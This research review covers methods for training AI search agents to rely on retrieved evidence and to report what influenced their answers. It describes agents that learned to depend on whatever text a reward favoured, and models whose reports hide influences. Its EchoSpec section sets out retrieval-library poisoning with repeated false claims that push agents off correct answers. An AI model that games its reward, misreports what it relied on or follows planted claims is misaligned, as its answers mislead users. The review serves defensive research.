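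The think-answer bonus doesn't discourage an agent from trusting its own mistake, because an agent that wrongly concludes that Eleanor is the aunt and then answers "Eleanor" still earns the bonus. Only the information-think bonus could penalize the error, and only if the agent made it in the reasoning directly after the relevant search result.

### Rewarding reasoning that changes with the evidence

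Guo and colleagues' method, CIPO, doesn't need a judge during training. After each search, the agent writes its next reasoning and query. The software calculates how likely that text was with the search result visible, then blocks the model's attention to the result and calculates it again:

evidence score = [log P(next step, result visible) − log P(next step, result hidden)] / m

Here m is the number of tokens in the step. If a 20-token step has a log-probability of −10 with the result visible and −30 with it hidden, the score is 1, so each token was on average about 2.7 times as likely when the agent could see the result. A score near 0 means the agent would probably have written the same thing without the result.

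The score rewards any response to retrieved text, including irrelevant text, so CIPO combines it with a reward for correct answers. The table shows the effect of each part on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward | Runs using supporting evidence | Runs using irrelevant evidence | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| Evidence score only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

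The accuracy gain is probably smaller than the table suggests. The table's first row matches the paper's figures for an existing Search-R1 model. GRPO, a standard training algorithm, scored 42.9 in the same paper, and CIPO scored 7.5 points higher than that.

The researchers also varied which text the software hid while they trained a 3-billion-parameter model. Answer F1 was 45.6 when it hid the whole search result, 38.2 when it hid a random part of the context, and 34.5 when it hid only irrelevant passages. In the last case, 45.3% of runs relied on irrelevant evidence, because the agents had learned to depend on whatever text the score rewarded them for using.

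GPT-5.5 judged 41.9% of CIPO's runs to be driven mainly by evidence, compared with 29.9% for a competing method, so most runs still weren't. The evidence score also covers only the agent's next reasoning and query. An agent could use a page to choose its next search but still answer from an earlier guess, and only the reward for correct answers would penalize this.

*CARE-3D* (2026) uses a similar reward for agents that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes. Before this training, about a third of the model's wrong answers (103 of 317) stayed the same when the researchers hid the evidence, so those answers didn't depend on it.

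Two other methods aim more directly at a wrong belief already in the context. *FALCA* (2026) adds a "falsifier" that looks for evidence against a search agent's hypothesis and inserts a report into the agent's context. In one published run, the report led the agent to drop a wrong hypothesis and search for the right candidate. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) trains agents to update an explicit belief after each observation. In its example, an ordinary agent kept acting on a mistaken belief after observations contradicted it, while agents trained this way revised theirs. Some of its tests used a simulated household, which is quite different from document search. Single examples can't show how often either method corrects an agent.

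### Training a model to report what it relied on

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to tell users which input had influenced an answer. In their method, CREDIT, the model ends its response with a line beginning "RELIED ON". The researchers then remove an input, such as a retrieved passage, and ask the question four more times. They count the passage as influential if the model originally gave the passage's answer but gives it at most once without the passage, and as not influential if the model still gives that answer at least three times. They rewrite the last line to match, leave the reasoning and answer unchanged, and train the model on the edited response.

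The score for these reports is the average of two rates: how often the model names an influential input, and how often it correctly leaves out one that had no influence. Random reporting scores 50%. For suggestions from users, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49% to 86%. The same training with shuffled labels gave 50%, so the model had learned more than the format. Eleven leading models without this training scored 50% to 66%.

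CREDIT training made influences on the model's answers visible in its reports but did not reduce those influences. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 59% of the time before training and 57% after.

A version trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning scored 74% there but 50% in its final answer, so a user who saw only the answer would learn nothing about the influence. CREDIT's reports were less reliable when two inputs disagreed, scoring 75%. Training barely helped Qwen3-8B with notes in the system prompt. The study covered only information from outside the model. The same removal test could show whether an answer depends on the agent's own earlier inference, but nobody has reported trying that.

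### Whether trained agents follow false documents

Neither the faithfulness bonuses nor CIPO's evidence score checks whether a page is true, so a model may follow a false one. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) has the best measurements of this risk. The study added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a library of 21 million Wikipedia passages, while the page with the correct answer stayed available.

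Eight copies of a false claim made agents abandon 58% to 73% of the answers they had previously gotten right. Search-R1 followed the false claim in 66% of such cases, compared with 61% for the model it was trained from. Training on correct answers alone also made agents much less likely to say they didn't know. When the researchers deleted the evidence, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of the time before such training and 3% to 14% of the time after it.

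The copies worked mainly by keeping the correct page out of the agent's context. They filled the top search results, and the agent stopped searching. With eight copies in the library, agents followed the false claim 70% to 85% of the time when they never retrieved the correct page, and 25% to 34% of the time when they did. Part of this gap may be because the correct page is easier to find on easier questions.

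Yang and colleagues then trained agents on altered libraries. Some contained copies of a true or false claim, and others had the original page rewritten or deleted. The agents first learned from example runs that searched past the copies. After that, they earned 1 point for a correct answer with the original page in hand or for declining when no evidence existed, 0.25 for a correct answer without the page, 0 for declining unnecessarily, and −λ for a wrong answer. An agent that has found the page and is right with probability p gains more by answering than by declining when:

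p > λ / (1 + λ)

The researchers set λ to 0.1, which makes answering worthwhile at any probability above 9%. Setting λ to 1 would raise that threshold to 50%.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Followed the false claim | Found the correct page | Answered correctly | Declined when the evidence was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Trained on correct answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
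| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

The first three columns show results with eight copies of the false claim, and the first covers only questions the agent had answered correctly without them. EchoSpec halved the rate of following the false claim, but its agents still answered only about one question in six correctly. They also declined to answer 27.8% of the time when the evidence was available, so they weren't good at telling when it was missing. TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of similar passages, did slightly better than EchoSpec against eight copies, at 22.8%, but much worse against a single copy, at 35.4% compared with EchoSpec's 14.3%. Using both lowered the rate for eight copies to 12.8%.

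These results suggest that training can teach an agent both to use evidence and to resist some false claims, if the training data requires both. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) also describes training meant to make a model use helpful passages but keep its own answer when a passage is misleading.

But the examples have to be closely matched. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that models could learn to answer or decline based on a passage's data source when passages with enough information came from one source and passages without it came from another. Yang and colleagues reduced that risk by wording true and false claims identically except for the answer.
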